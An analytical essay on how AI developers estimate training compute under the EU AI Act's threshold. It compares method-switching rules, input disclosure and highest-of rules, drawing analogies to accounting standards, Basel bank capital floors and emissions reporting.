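Under IAS 8's rules for estimates, the switch keeps all three models below the threshold. With restatement, C drops below it but B rises above it, as if the developer had used the architecture method from the beginning. The developer can still choose which method applies to all three models, but it can no longer pick the lowest figure for each model.

While the regulator considers the request, C's estimate stays at 1.15 and C counts as over the threshold. This delay may inconvenience a developer with a good reason to switch methods, but without it, the developer could release C with fewer duties and argue about the method afterwards.

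Restatement doesn't catch every convenient switch. Suppose the developer had instead declared the architecture method, reported 0.80 for A, and then asked to use the hardware method for B, which lowers B from 1.10 to 0.85. Restating A raises it only to 0.95, so neither model crosses the threshold. Only the requirement for a good reason can stop this switch. If the regulator accepts a weak reason, the switch works against the developer only if it trains a third model, such as C, which the hardware method puts at 1.15.

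Smaller refinements can also move a model across the threshold. Using a detailed architecture formula changes the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B by only about 6%. But if the same refinement raised the estimates for a developer's earlier models by 6%, any model previously reported at more than about 9.4 × 10^24 would cross the threshold. A rule that covered only switches between the two main methods would not apply to this change.

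### When a new architecture needs a new formula

The old formula does not fit some models, and Erben and colleagues give several examples. Some NVIDIA chips can save work when half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so the developer should count only the other half. In direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a second, frozen copy of the model also processes each token. This adds two operations to the usual six, so the formula becomes 8 × P × D. Both adjustments come from counting the operations the chips perform.

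Their suggestion for BitNet, a design that stores parameters in a very low-precision format, is much harder to defend. BitNet replaces ordinary multiplications with far cheaper operations. According to the energy figures in the study, an ordinary multiplication and addition together use 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the BitNet equivalents use 0.20. The ratio is 38.3, and dividing the usual six operations by 38.3 gives a new formula:

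C ≈ 0.16 × P × D

Energy use does not measure the number of operations. If it did, a developer could reduce its training compute by buying more efficient chips. The usual six operations are three multiplications and three additions. Even if BitNet eliminated every multiplication during training, the three additions would remain, so a coefficient of 0.16 would be almost 20 times too low.

The study is also inconsistent on this point. It discusses the coefficient as a way to estimate training compute, but a footnote describes it as an estimate of "inference compute", the compute used to run a finished model. The main text advises developers to calculate the operations actually performed, and the annex recommends counting all operations equally, regardless of precision. The European Commission's guidelines agree with the annex.

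The choice of coefficient could determine whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. Suppose a developer trains a BitNet-style model with a trillion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 36 times the EU threshold. The energy-based formula gives 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. If the developer reported both figures when switching formulas, an official would at least see clearly that the switch had put the model below the threshold.

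A developer that proposes a new formula should derive it from the operations performed for each token and then test it on a short training run. It could use a profiler to count the model's operations, but it should also compare the result with the chips' own counters, because software can miscount. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, found a threefold overcount in Megatron-LM.

Counting the operations still leaves a legal question about designs like BitNet. If a model's additions use integers, a developer could argue that they are not floating-point operations and so do not count towards the EU threshold. The guidelines' phrase "all operations" suggests otherwise but does not mention integers. California's law avoids the problem by counting integer operations. Whether to count them is a question about the counting boundary, so the Commission should decide it for all developers rather than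 leave it to the first developer to propose a new formula.

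## Disclosing the inputs behind an estimate

An official who knows which method a developer declared still doesn't know whether the other method would have put the model over the threshold. To find out, the official needs the inputs to both formulas. A full-disclosure rule would require the developer to include those inputs with every estimate. The developer could still report the figure it preferred, but the official could calculate the other one.

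### The inputs for each formula

To redo a hardware-based estimate, an outsider needs the number and type of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed in the number format used for training, and their utilisation. To redo an architecture-based estimate, they need the number of active parameters and the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. The developer should give these inputs separately for each phase of training, because the chips, data and utilisation may change between phases.

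The utilisation figure is of little use unless the developer also defines utilisation. When training uses several types of chip, the European Commission has developers average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. That average is accurate only while all the chips are running, so listing the chip-hours for each type is safer.

Model C from the three-model example shows how the inputs work. Suppose that C is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 100 billion, and that its developer has these records:

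| | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s |
| Time running | 70 days | 14 days |
| Peak speed in 16-bit formats | 989 trillion FLOP per second | 989 trillion FLOP per second |
| Utilisation, from the chips' counters | 41% | 35% |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens, including repeats | 13.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

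Pre-training: 4,000 × (70 × 86,400) × 989 × 10^12 × 0.41 ≈ 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Post-training: 4,000 × (14 × 86,400) × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. For both phases together, the architecture formula gives:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

In the units of the example, these are the familiar 1.15 and 0.90.

### Finding the figure that the developer did not report

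Under free choice, the developer reported 0.90 for C. If it disclosed only the parameters and tokens behind that figure, a reader could check the multiplication but would learn nothing about the 1.15 estimate. If it also had to disclose the chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, the reader could calculate 1.15 in a few minutes and see that the threshold lies between the two estimates.

Other tests would probably have missed this. The two estimates for C differ by a factor of 1.28, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat an implausibly large gap between the two methods as evidence of non-compliance, and give a factor of more than ten as an example. A tenfold test might catch a developer that left out most of its training, but a much smaller gap can decide whether a model near the threshold crosses it.

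The figures for each phase also help the reader see why the methods disagree. In pre-training, the hardware method gives 0.98 and the architecture method 0.81, a gap of 0.17. In the earlier example, recomputation accounted for 0.13 of C's total and model evaluations for 0.04, and developers don't have to count either. If all of that work happened during pre-training, it explains the whole gap.

In post-training, the hardware method gives 0.17 and the architecture method 0.09, so one figure is almost twice the other. An official might ask whether the developer had counted the text that C generated during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If C generated 4 trillion tokens that the developer left out of its count, the missing compute is:

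2 × (100 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 0.08 in the example's units, which equals the gap in post-training. The Commission's general rule would count it because the work contributed to the model's capabilities. The architecture figure therefore rises to 0.98, and the hardware figure falls to 0.98 once the developer removes recomputation and evaluations. Disclosure here reveals an omission but also gives the official good reason to believe that C is below the threshold.

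The answer will usually be less clear, and it depends heavily on utilisation. At full speed, C's chips could have performed 2.87 × 10^25 operations in 84 days, so the model crosses the threshold at an average utilisation of 34.8%. The total is 0.98 × 10^25 operations at 34% and 1.03 × 10^25 at 36%. Even rounding matters, because a developer that wrote "35%" could mean anything from 34.5% to 35.5%, which gives a total between 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.02 × 10^25.

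If the developer kept its utilisation secret, a reader who tried the usual range of 20% to 60% would get totals from 0.57 to 1.72, which is too wide a range to be useful. A utilisation figure without a definition could be worse. C's utilisation is 40% when measured by the chips' counters but 31% when calculated from the model's design. A reader who put 31% into the hardware formula would only get back the architecture figure of 0.90, and might wrongly think that two independent methods agreed.

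### What existing rules and proposals require

The AI Act requires much less than this. Annex XI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the number of parameters, the number of data points, computational resources, training time and energy consumption. It also covers "other relevant details related to the training", which could include utilisation, but a developer can easily argue that it does not. These requirements apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

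The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories can record the required information in its *Model Documentation Form*. They enter their training compute to at least two significant figures and describe how they measured or estimated it. They also give the training time in days and in chip-days for each type of chip, such as 2 × 10^5 H100 days.

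Erben and colleagues go further. At different points in their study, they recommend that developers keep or provide nearly everything an outsider would need.

| Input | Annex XI | Code of Practice form | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | Computational resources and training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Chips for each phase, and training duration |
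| Peak speed and number format | Not mentioned | No field | Hardware specifications and number format |
| Utilisation | Not mentioned | No field | Measured rates, and rates from trial runs |
| Parameters | Number of parameters | Total number, to at least two significant figures | Number of parameters, and which are active |
| Tokens | Number of data points | Size of the dataset, to at least two significant figures | Token counts and text lengths |
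| Method | Not mentioned | A description | A formula for each phase, with assumptions |

A developer could fill in the form correctly for C and still leave an official unable to reproduce either estimate. Suppose C's 15 trillion training tokens came from a dataset of 10 trillion, with some of it repeated. The developer would enter 400 billion parameters and could enter 10 trillion tokens. Putting those into the architecture formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold and 2.7 times the developer's figure. The developer might mention the repeated data when describing its training process, but the form has no separate field for it.

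The rounded chip-day figure is just as unhelpful. C used 336,000 chip-days, which rounds to 3 × 10^5, a figure that could stand for anything between 250,000 and 350,000. Even an official who knew that utilisation was 40% would get a total between 0.85 and 1.20. In the worst case, such as 149,000 chip-days rounded to 1 × 10^5, the true amount is 49% above the recorded one. It makes little sense to allow an error that large in an input to an estimate that has to be accurate to within 30%, especially when reporting two more digits would be no burden on the developer.

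Casper and colleagues propose that a developer report separately on each distinct activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing. The developer would describe what it did and why, justify any estimates, show its calculation, and give the resulting cost and compute. It would also explain whether the activity relied on open resources or served only to reduce risks, since the proposal would exempt some of that work.

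This format exposes decisions about the counting boundary better than the others do. C's report would list the evaluations on their own line, with 0.04 beside them and a reason for excluding them. But Casper and colleagues don't specify which inputs a calculation must contain, so a developer might give only "8.06 million chip-hours at our usual efficiency" as its calculation. The best rule would probably combine their itemised report with the inputs that Erben and colleagues list.

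Disclosing the cost of each activity could also provide a rough check on the reported chip-hours. If C's developer reported paying $16 million for chips that rent for $2 an hour, it would have paid for about 8 million chip-hours, close to the 8.06 million it disclosed.

None of these proposals would require developers to send officials large volumes of logs. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so separate logs for every chip would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time. These figures are enough to redo the hardware estimate for each phase, although an auditor might still want to see some of the logs behind them.

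### What developers have disclosed

Few developers have published enough for an outsider to run both formulas. According to Erben and colleagues, developers rarely report training compute, and those who do often say nothing about the method. They also wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

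The 2025 report on the first Apertus models is an encouraging exception. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it gives the total training compute, the number of tokens and the chip-hours of the main run, so a reader can calculate the implied utilisation and see that it is plausible.

Two technical reports from 2026 are useful because they define utilisation. The report on Beam bases it on the model's design, while the one on Innata-0 gives it both with and without the frozen network.

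Two well-known disclosures from 2024 had important gaps. Erben and colleagues hold up Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B as an example of the documentation they want, including a cluster of 16,384 H100s. But they point out that it lacks complete information about the dataset and specific training timelines. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 led to a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that the developer made V3 partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and that the $6 million excludes the compute used to train R1. A reader could check every multiplication behind the budget without noticing the exclusion. (The Commission also excludes the training of parent models, so V3's EU total could leave it out too.)

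### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these inputs secret. Competitors can learn how a company built its model from the number of active parameters and the amount of data. According to Erben and colleagues, developers may regard both as proprietary, and utilisation can also be confidential but is usually less sensitive. The amount spent on each phase might be sensitive too, since it could show a rival how much the company was investing in reinforcement learning.

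Developers could avoid much of the problem by publishing only aggregate hardware figures. For C, the developer could publish 8.06 million H100-hours, a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an average utilisation of 40%. Anyone could then calculate the total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP without learning how many parameters C has or what data it used.

The developer could also publish the architecture-based total without its inputs. The total reveals only the product of parameters and tokens. For example, 100 billion active parameters with 15 trillion tokens give the same 0.90 as 150 billion with 10 trillion. A rival could try to separate the two by guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters, r, because the formula then gives:

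P = √(C / 6r)

C's ratio is 150 tokens per parameter. A rival that guessed 20 would conclude that C had about 274 billion active parameters, almost three times the true number. A better guess would give a closer estimate, but a developer takes that risk whenever it publishes its training compute in any form.

A developer could give the remaining inputs only to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, officials who receive information from the form must respect trade secrets and protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures. This addresses the worry about competitors better than the worry about security. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates its own security risk. An office that held the detailed training records of every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers.

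The developer could keep the most sensitive records and let an independent auditor inspect them on site. The auditor would compare the reported inputs with the logs, count the active parameters and tell the regulator whether both totals were right, so the regulator would not need to hold the design. An audit costs more than a filing and depends on the auditor's independence, so it makes most sense for models near the threshold.

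Researchers and rivals can check a published estimate at no cost to the regulator, and they can compare developers. Officials can check a confidential filing in more detail, but nobody else will notice if they don't. Readers of either can redo the arithmetic, but they need an audit or other outside evidence to tell whether the inputs are true.

Cloud companies could provide some of that evidence. They already record customers' use of chips for billing, so one could confirm that C's developer had rented 4,000 H100s for 84 days. Erben and colleagues warn that such records give only an upper bound, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The check is also less valuable when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes compulsory reporting difficult, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging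 developers to request the records voluntarily as proof of compliance.

Officials could also estimate chip-hours from energy consumption, which the developer already enters in the form. Suppose each H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws one kilowatt. If the developer reports 8,060 megawatt-hours for C, that implies 8.06 million chip-hours. But the developer may have calculated its energy figure from the chip-hours, in which case the two will agree, so officials would first have to ask whether the energy figure came from a meter.

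Developers could sensibly publish both totals, the methods and the aggregate hardware figures, file the other inputs with the AI Office, and keep the logs for an auditor. This would reveal little that helps their competitors, and outsiders could still see when the two totals fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Who can act on the figures

A developer that discloses its inputs can still report 0.90 for C, defend its use of the architecture formula and stay below the threshold. It has a reason to choose differently only if it expects somebody to notice the 1.15 figure and act on it. Customers and journalists might embarrass the company, but only the Commission can decide that C is a model with systemic risk.

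The Commission has had the power to designate such models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a developer also risks a fine for ignoring a request for documents or giving incomplete or misleading answers. An official may struggle to prove that 0.90 was not the developer's best judgement, but can much more easily show that the developer failed to provide the chip-hours when asked.

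According to the European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers when those are not enough. This seems about right for an unexplained gap between two estimates. The developer of C could explain the 0.08 in one meeting if it had the records.

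If the conversation went badly, officials could ask to examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets them require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. They may also appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts the experts have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. With this access, an expert could count C's 400 billion parameters in the weights and learn from the code that each token uses 100 billion. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model processed or how long the chips ran, so the expert would still need the training logs.

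Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first formal requests for information, in August 2026, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the duties that apply to them. This focus is reasonable after a summer of security incidents, but it suggests that compute estimates are not yet a top priority.

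Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use. A full-disclosure rule would help with this, but only if the AI Office had staff with the time and expertise to read what developers sent.

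Officials also have to know when to ask. Under the Code of Practice, a request for information from the form must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the office's work at the time. This suits an investigation of a company that officials already suspect, but is much less suitable for discovering that a model reported at 0.90 has another estimate of 1.15, because officials may have no reason to suspect anything until they have seen the inputs.

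The simplest solution is for developers to attach the inputs to the filing that declares their method, and update them when training ends. If developers had to do this for every model above 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office could run both formulas itself and look closely only at models whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The calculation would be routine, and most developers would not face a closer review.

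The office would have time to spot problems, because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or after it ends if it is continuing. A formal request for information restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. Signatories of the code keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, so officials could usually compare an early estimate with a later one. But an old version of the form would contain only the rounded chip-days, with no separate entry for utilisation, unless the rules also required developers to keep the inputs themselves.

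Companies that build on a model could also alert the office, because they may complain to it about the developer if they give reasons. The one-third limit for modified models gives them a direct interest in the estimate. But the form's compute figure is for public authorities only. These companies receive only one piece of information about the model's size, a range for its number of parameters, which for C would be "100B—500B".

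## Reporting the highest of several methods

Disclosure lets an official calculate the figure that a developer chose not to report, but the developer still decides which figure counts. A highest-of rule would remove that choice by requiring the developer to run several specified methods and report the largest result. In the three-model example, the developer would report 0.95 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.15 for C. B and C would cross the threshold, while under free choice none of the models does.

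A developer that had to report the highest of several estimates would have nothing to gain from picking a method. But this rule overstates compute on average, and a developer could exploit any details the regulator didn't specify.

### What the rule has to specify

Two methods are enough, one based on hardware and one on architecture. Adding more would raise the reported figure even if every method were unbiased, because the largest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. If the errors are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the highest estimate is typically 18% above the true amount with two methods, 29% with three, and 59% with ten.

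Both methods also need the same counting boundary. In the worked example, the uncorrected estimates for C were 0.90 and 1.15, but both methods gave 0.98 once they covered the same work. A regulator that took the higher uncorrected estimate would have mistakenly put C over the threshold. If the developer can't attribute the gap to a difference in the work counted, the estimates stay at 0.90 and 1.15.

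Training has several phases, so the rule must say whether the developer compares totals or phases. For the earlier model with separate estimates for pre-training and post-training, the two methods give totals of 1.05 and 1.02, so comparing totals gives 1.05. Adding the higher figure for each phase gives 0.80 + 0.35 = 1.15. Comparing totals is better because adding the higher figures can never give a lower result, and it overstates more as the number of phases grows. If only one method works for a phase, the developer can use that method's figure in both totals.

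A rule to report the highest figure needs particular care when a developer builds a model by combining others. In their main text, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest amount of compute that went into any one component. A model built from ten others that each took 0.9 units of compute would then count as 0.9, although training them took 9. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, and in their annex they add up the separate contributions instead. The European Commission's guidelines also include the compute used to train the combined weights. A highest-of rule should therefore add up the compute for all parts of the work and take the maximum only across estimation methods.

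For developers that have not measured their utilisation, the rule could set a high default, such as 60%, the top of the range in the JRC study. For the main run of the first Apertus model, 60% would give 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the total in the developer's own report. The default would often be wrong, but developers could avoid it by measuring their utilisation.

A developer may also be unable to run one of the methods, perhaps because its chip logs are missing. The regulator could borrow the test in IAS 8 and excuse the developer only if it has made "every reasonable effort" to run the method. The developer would still benefit from losing a method, because the typical report is 18% too high with two methods and about right with one, a fall of roughly 16%. Adding 18% to the remaining estimate would remove this incentive. For model B, this would raise the hardware figure from 0.85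 to 1.00, right on the threshold.

### Five ways to combine two estimates

A regulator with two estimates, a and b, doesn't have to use the highest or the lowest. It could average them, and there are three common ways to do so:

Harmonic mean: 2ab/(a + b)

Geometric mean: √(ab)

Arithmetic mean: (a + b)/2

If a is the lower estimate, the five possible results always come in the same order:

a ≤ 2ab/(a + b) ≤ √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 ≤ b

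The right-hand end is easy to prove. Since a is no larger than b, (a + b)/2 is no larger than (b + b)/2, which is b. The arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean because a square cannot be negative:

(a + b)/2 − √(ab) = (√b − √a)²/2 ≥ 0

The harmonic mean equals the geometric mean multiplied by the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean:

2ab/(a + b) = √(ab) × [√(ab) ÷ ((a + b)/2)]

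That ratio is at most 1, so the harmonic mean cannot exceed the geometric mean. Finally, a + b is at most 2b, so 2ab/(a + b) is at least 2ab/(2b), which is a. All five results are equal when a = b, and otherwise they all differ.

For the three models, the results are:

| Model | Lowest | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
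| B | 0.85 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.975 | **1.10** |
| C | 0.90 | **1.010** | **1.017** | **1.025** | **1.15** |

With any of the three means, only C is over the threshold, and the means for each model are within 2% of each other. The choice of mean matters much more when the estimates are far apart. If one estimate is r times the other, the arithmetic mean is (1 + r)²/(4r) times the harmonic mean. This ratio is 1.03 when r = 1.4, as in an average pair, and about 3 when r = 10. For the Commission's Model H, where the estimates differ about tenfold, the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the arithmetic mean is 3.6 × 10^23.

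### Why the JRC study's harmonic mean leans the wrong way

In their annex, Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean as more robust, but don't explain why they prefer it to the other means. The hardware method they prefer in the main text also puts only C over the threshold, but by 15%, compared with 1% under the harmonic mean. An official would treat those two results very differently, and Erben and colleagues don't explain how their two recommendations fit together.

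The geometric mean suits two estimates of the same training run better than the harmonic mean does, because the estimates are not rates and their errors are multiplicative. The geometric mean averages them on the log scale. People normally use the harmonic mean for rates. For example, a driver who goes to town at 30 kilometres an hour and returns at 60 averages 40, because the slower leg takes longer.

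The harmonic mean is robust against one estimate that is far too high, but a single low estimate can pull it down sharply. For a lower estimate a and a higher estimate b, it equals 2a multiplied by b/(a + b), a fraction below 1, so it is always less than twice the lower estimate. If a developer can get one method down to half the threshold, the harmonic mean will be below the threshold whatever the other method gives. With estimates of 0.5 and 1.8 times the threshold, the harmonic mean is 0.78 times the threshold, while the arithmetic mean is 1.15 times. The harmonic mean is therefore a poor choice for a regulator that worries mostly about low reports.

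For mixed number formats, however, the study accepts a possible overestimate as a "conservative baseline" because this suits a risk-based system. The same argument would favour the highest estimate over the harmonic mean.

### What the highest figure costs

With two unbiased methods, the highest estimate overstates compute for the same reason that the lowest understates it, and by the same amount on the log scale. For unrelated errors with σ = 0.3, that amount is 0.17, which is where the 18% comes from. (The corresponding understatement is 16% because equal distances on the log scale are unequal percentages.)

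The cost falls on developers whose models are really below the threshold. With the same values, the chance that each rule puts a model over the threshold is:

| Rule | True compute 0.85 | True compute 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 9% | 53% |
| One declared method | 29% | 73% |
| Geometric mean | 22% | 80% |
| Highest estimate | 50% | 93% |

The highest-of rule misses only 7% of models at 1.20, but it wrongly catches half of those at 0.85. The geometric mean does better than a single declared method in both columns, because averaging cancels some of the error. If every developer ran both methods honestly, the geometric mean would probably be the best rule for most purposes. The case for reporting the highest figure depends on how developers behave when they want a low figure.

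An 18% overstatement is small compared with the growth of training compute, which Erben and colleagues put at four- to five-fold a year. A developer whose models grew at that rate would reach the threshold only about six weeks early. But a university or small company that trains one model at 0.85 of the threshold, and nothing larger, would otherwise never reach it. The study warns that catching too many models could hurt research institutions and smaller developers in particular. It also cites aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026, which could stretch the regulator's staff.

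### Raising the threshold or ordering a review

The regulator could raise the threshold by 18% to cancel the average overstatement. A model with a true compute of 0.85 would then have a 25% chance of crossing it, and one at 1.20 would have a 77% chance. This is much fairer than the unadjusted rule, but slightly worse in both cases than using the geometric mean with the original threshold.

The right adjustment also depends on how large the errors are and how closely they are related, which nobody knows well. If their correlation is 0.5, the threshold should rise by 13% instead of 18%. Model C, at 1.15, would cross a threshold raised by 13% but not one raised by 18%, and Model B would cross neither. A developer that could run only one method would benefit from the higher threshold without having an overstated estimate, unless the rule also adjusted that developer's estimate. And according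 to the JRC study, Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updating the threshold in light of technological developments, which is a rather different reason from correcting a bias in the estimation rule.

A better option is to let the highest figure trigger a review. If either method put a model over the threshold, the developer would send the AI Office the inputs to both and explain why the results differ. Officials would then settle on a best estimate, which would decide whether the extra duties apply. This fits the Act better because the Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used, and the highest estimate may be one that neither the developer nor the AI Office believes.

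Officials would mostly review models near the threshold. With the values in the table, a model at 0.85 would have a 50% chance of a review, compared with 2% for a model at 0.50. In the three-model example, officials would review B and C but not A. If C's developer had the records from the worked example, it could show that both corrected estimates were 0.98 and avoid the extra duties.

Without a review, a developer wrongly covered by the rule would have trouble getting that corrected. Article 52(2) lets it argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but this would help little if its complaint was that the model never exceeded the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that the absence of systemic risk may be hard to argue before training, when there is no model to test.

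A review takes time, and the developer may want to release its model in the meantime. The regulator could treat the model as over the threshold until the review ends, and set itself a short deadline for deciding. Otherwise, a developer could gain months by delaying its explanation.

### How a developer could still get a low figure

If a developer derives utilisation from the model's design, the highest estimate is the architecture estimate, so the rule must require an independent measurement of utilisation. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate typically overstates compute by less than it would with independent errors, but both estimates are more likely to be too low at once.

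The estimates can also both be too low if the developer leaves the same compute out of each. If C's developer omitted post-training, the hardware estimate would fall from 1.15 to 0.98 and the architecture estimate from 0.90 to 0.81. The highest estimate would then be below the threshold, and so would C's reported compute. Adding more methods wouldn't correct this if they used the same incomplete records.

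A developer that wanted a low figure could also distort the inputs. To get C below the threshold, it would have to report average utilisation below 34.8% instead of the measured 40%. To get B below, whose architecture estimate is 1.10, it would have to leave out just over 9% of the training tokens. If it were free to choose its method, it could keep both models below the threshold without changing any inputs. The highest-of rule doesn't make inputs harder to falsify, but an official who finds a false input has much better evidence than one who only suspects that the developer chose a convenient method.

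### How bank capital rules use two calculations

Bank regulators have had a similar problem for years. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so it can absorb losses. To work out how much capital it needs, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. At a weight of 50%, a $100 loan adds $50 to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

International rules let large banks estimate some of these weights with their own models. Lower weights reduce the capital a bank must hold, so banks have a reason to prefer models that give low results. According to The Edge Singapore, a business magazine, the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, found that banks' models gave significantly different results for the same assets. A bank's capital requirement therefore depended partly on whose model it used. The differences don't prove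 that any bank skewed its model, since banks acting in good faith can still build models that disagree.

The committee responded with the "output floor", which stops a bank's modelled requirement from falling below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Under the timetable published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, the floor started at 50% in 2023 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2028. Until then, national supervisors may limit the resulting increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25%.

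Suppose a bank's own models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard method gives 140. In 2026, the floor is 65% of 140, or 91, so the bank uses 91. In 2027, the floor rises to 70%, or 98, but a supervisor that applies the 25% limit would hold the bank at 95, which is 25% above 76. When the floor reaches 72.5%, it is 101.5. Countries have not all followed the committee's plan, and *The Tower of Basel III*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes its implementation in the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented.

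*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a Risk.net article, reports the committee's forecast that the floor would raise requirements at almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021. The floor clearly has a practical effect, though these numbers don't show whether the modelled or the standard figures were closer to the truth. Its cost across the industry seems moderate. Another Risk.net article, *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*, gives that increase for 84 large international banks, using end-2024 data, but the figure covers the whole package of reforms, not just the floor.

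A 72.5% floor would do very little for a compute threshold. If a developer could report its lower estimate as long as it was at least 72.5% of the higher one, the minimum would be 0.80 for B and 0.83 for C. The developer's preferred figures of 0.85 and 0.90 exceed these. The floor would have to be above 87% to put C over the threshold and above 91% to do the same for B. A partial floor works for banks because every extra dollar of risk-weighted assets requires a little more capital, whereas raising a compute estimate has no effect unless the estimate crosses the threshold.

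### The American version and its likely repeal

The US rule for the largest banks is closer to a full highest-of rule. These banks calculate their capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, under both a standardised approach and an "advanced" one, and must use the lower ratio. If a bank has $10 billion of capital and the two approaches put its risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and $80 billion, its ratios are 10% and 12.5%, and it must use 10%.

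The legal basis is the Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under it, large banks' capital requirements "shall not be less than the generally applicable" ones. Kress (2026), in a co-signed letter to the regulators, explains that Senator Susan Collins objected to rules that let the largest institutions meet weaker standards than small banks. The amendment also forbids requirements lower than those in force in July 2010, a second floor that doesn't change when regulators rewrite their methods.

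In March 2026, US regulators proposed to drop the double calculation. The largest banks would use a single new approach, and the advanced approaches would disappear, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) from the OCC, one of the three agencies involved. The change is meant to reduce burden and improve consistency between banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve expects the proposals together to modestly lower capital in the banking system.

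A reasonable argument for the change is that a second calculation is most useful when the first gives a bank a lot of discretion, and the proposal replaces the advanced approaches with more standard ones. A compute regulator that prescribed a single precise method would also have less need for a highest-of rule.

Kress and the co-signatories argue that the change is probably unlawful. They cite the agencies' own calculations, in which the largest banks' risk-weighted assets would be lower under the new approach than under the one for smaller banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell defends the change by arguing that both approaches are "generally applicable", since any bank could opt into the new one, and that the floor is the lower of the two. Kress and the co-signatories reply that the new approach is not generally applicable because it is compulsory for only nine banking organisations.

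If courts accepted the law firm's reading, banks that must now use the stricter calculation could use the more lenient one, without any change to the statute's wording. A compute rule could go wrong in the same way if it referred to "a generally accepted method" without defining it. The rule should name its two methods and specify that the higher result counts.

The double calculation may not last long. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the central bank should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Repeal would be weak evidence that highest-of rules don't work, since regulators are also changing the underlying methods. But the push for repeal does suggest that such rules attract steady complaints about cost, and that a compute regulator should keep the second calculation inexpensive.

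### Two figures for a company's electricity

Companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions also calculate their emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, but they publish both results instead of choosing the higher. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions accounts, has called for both figures from companies that can buy electricity from particular sources. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure reflects the company's contracts, such as certificates for renewable power.

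Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 4,000 tonnes. If it buys wind certificates for 90% of its electricity, and the rest has the grid's average emissions, its market-based emissions are 400 tonnes.

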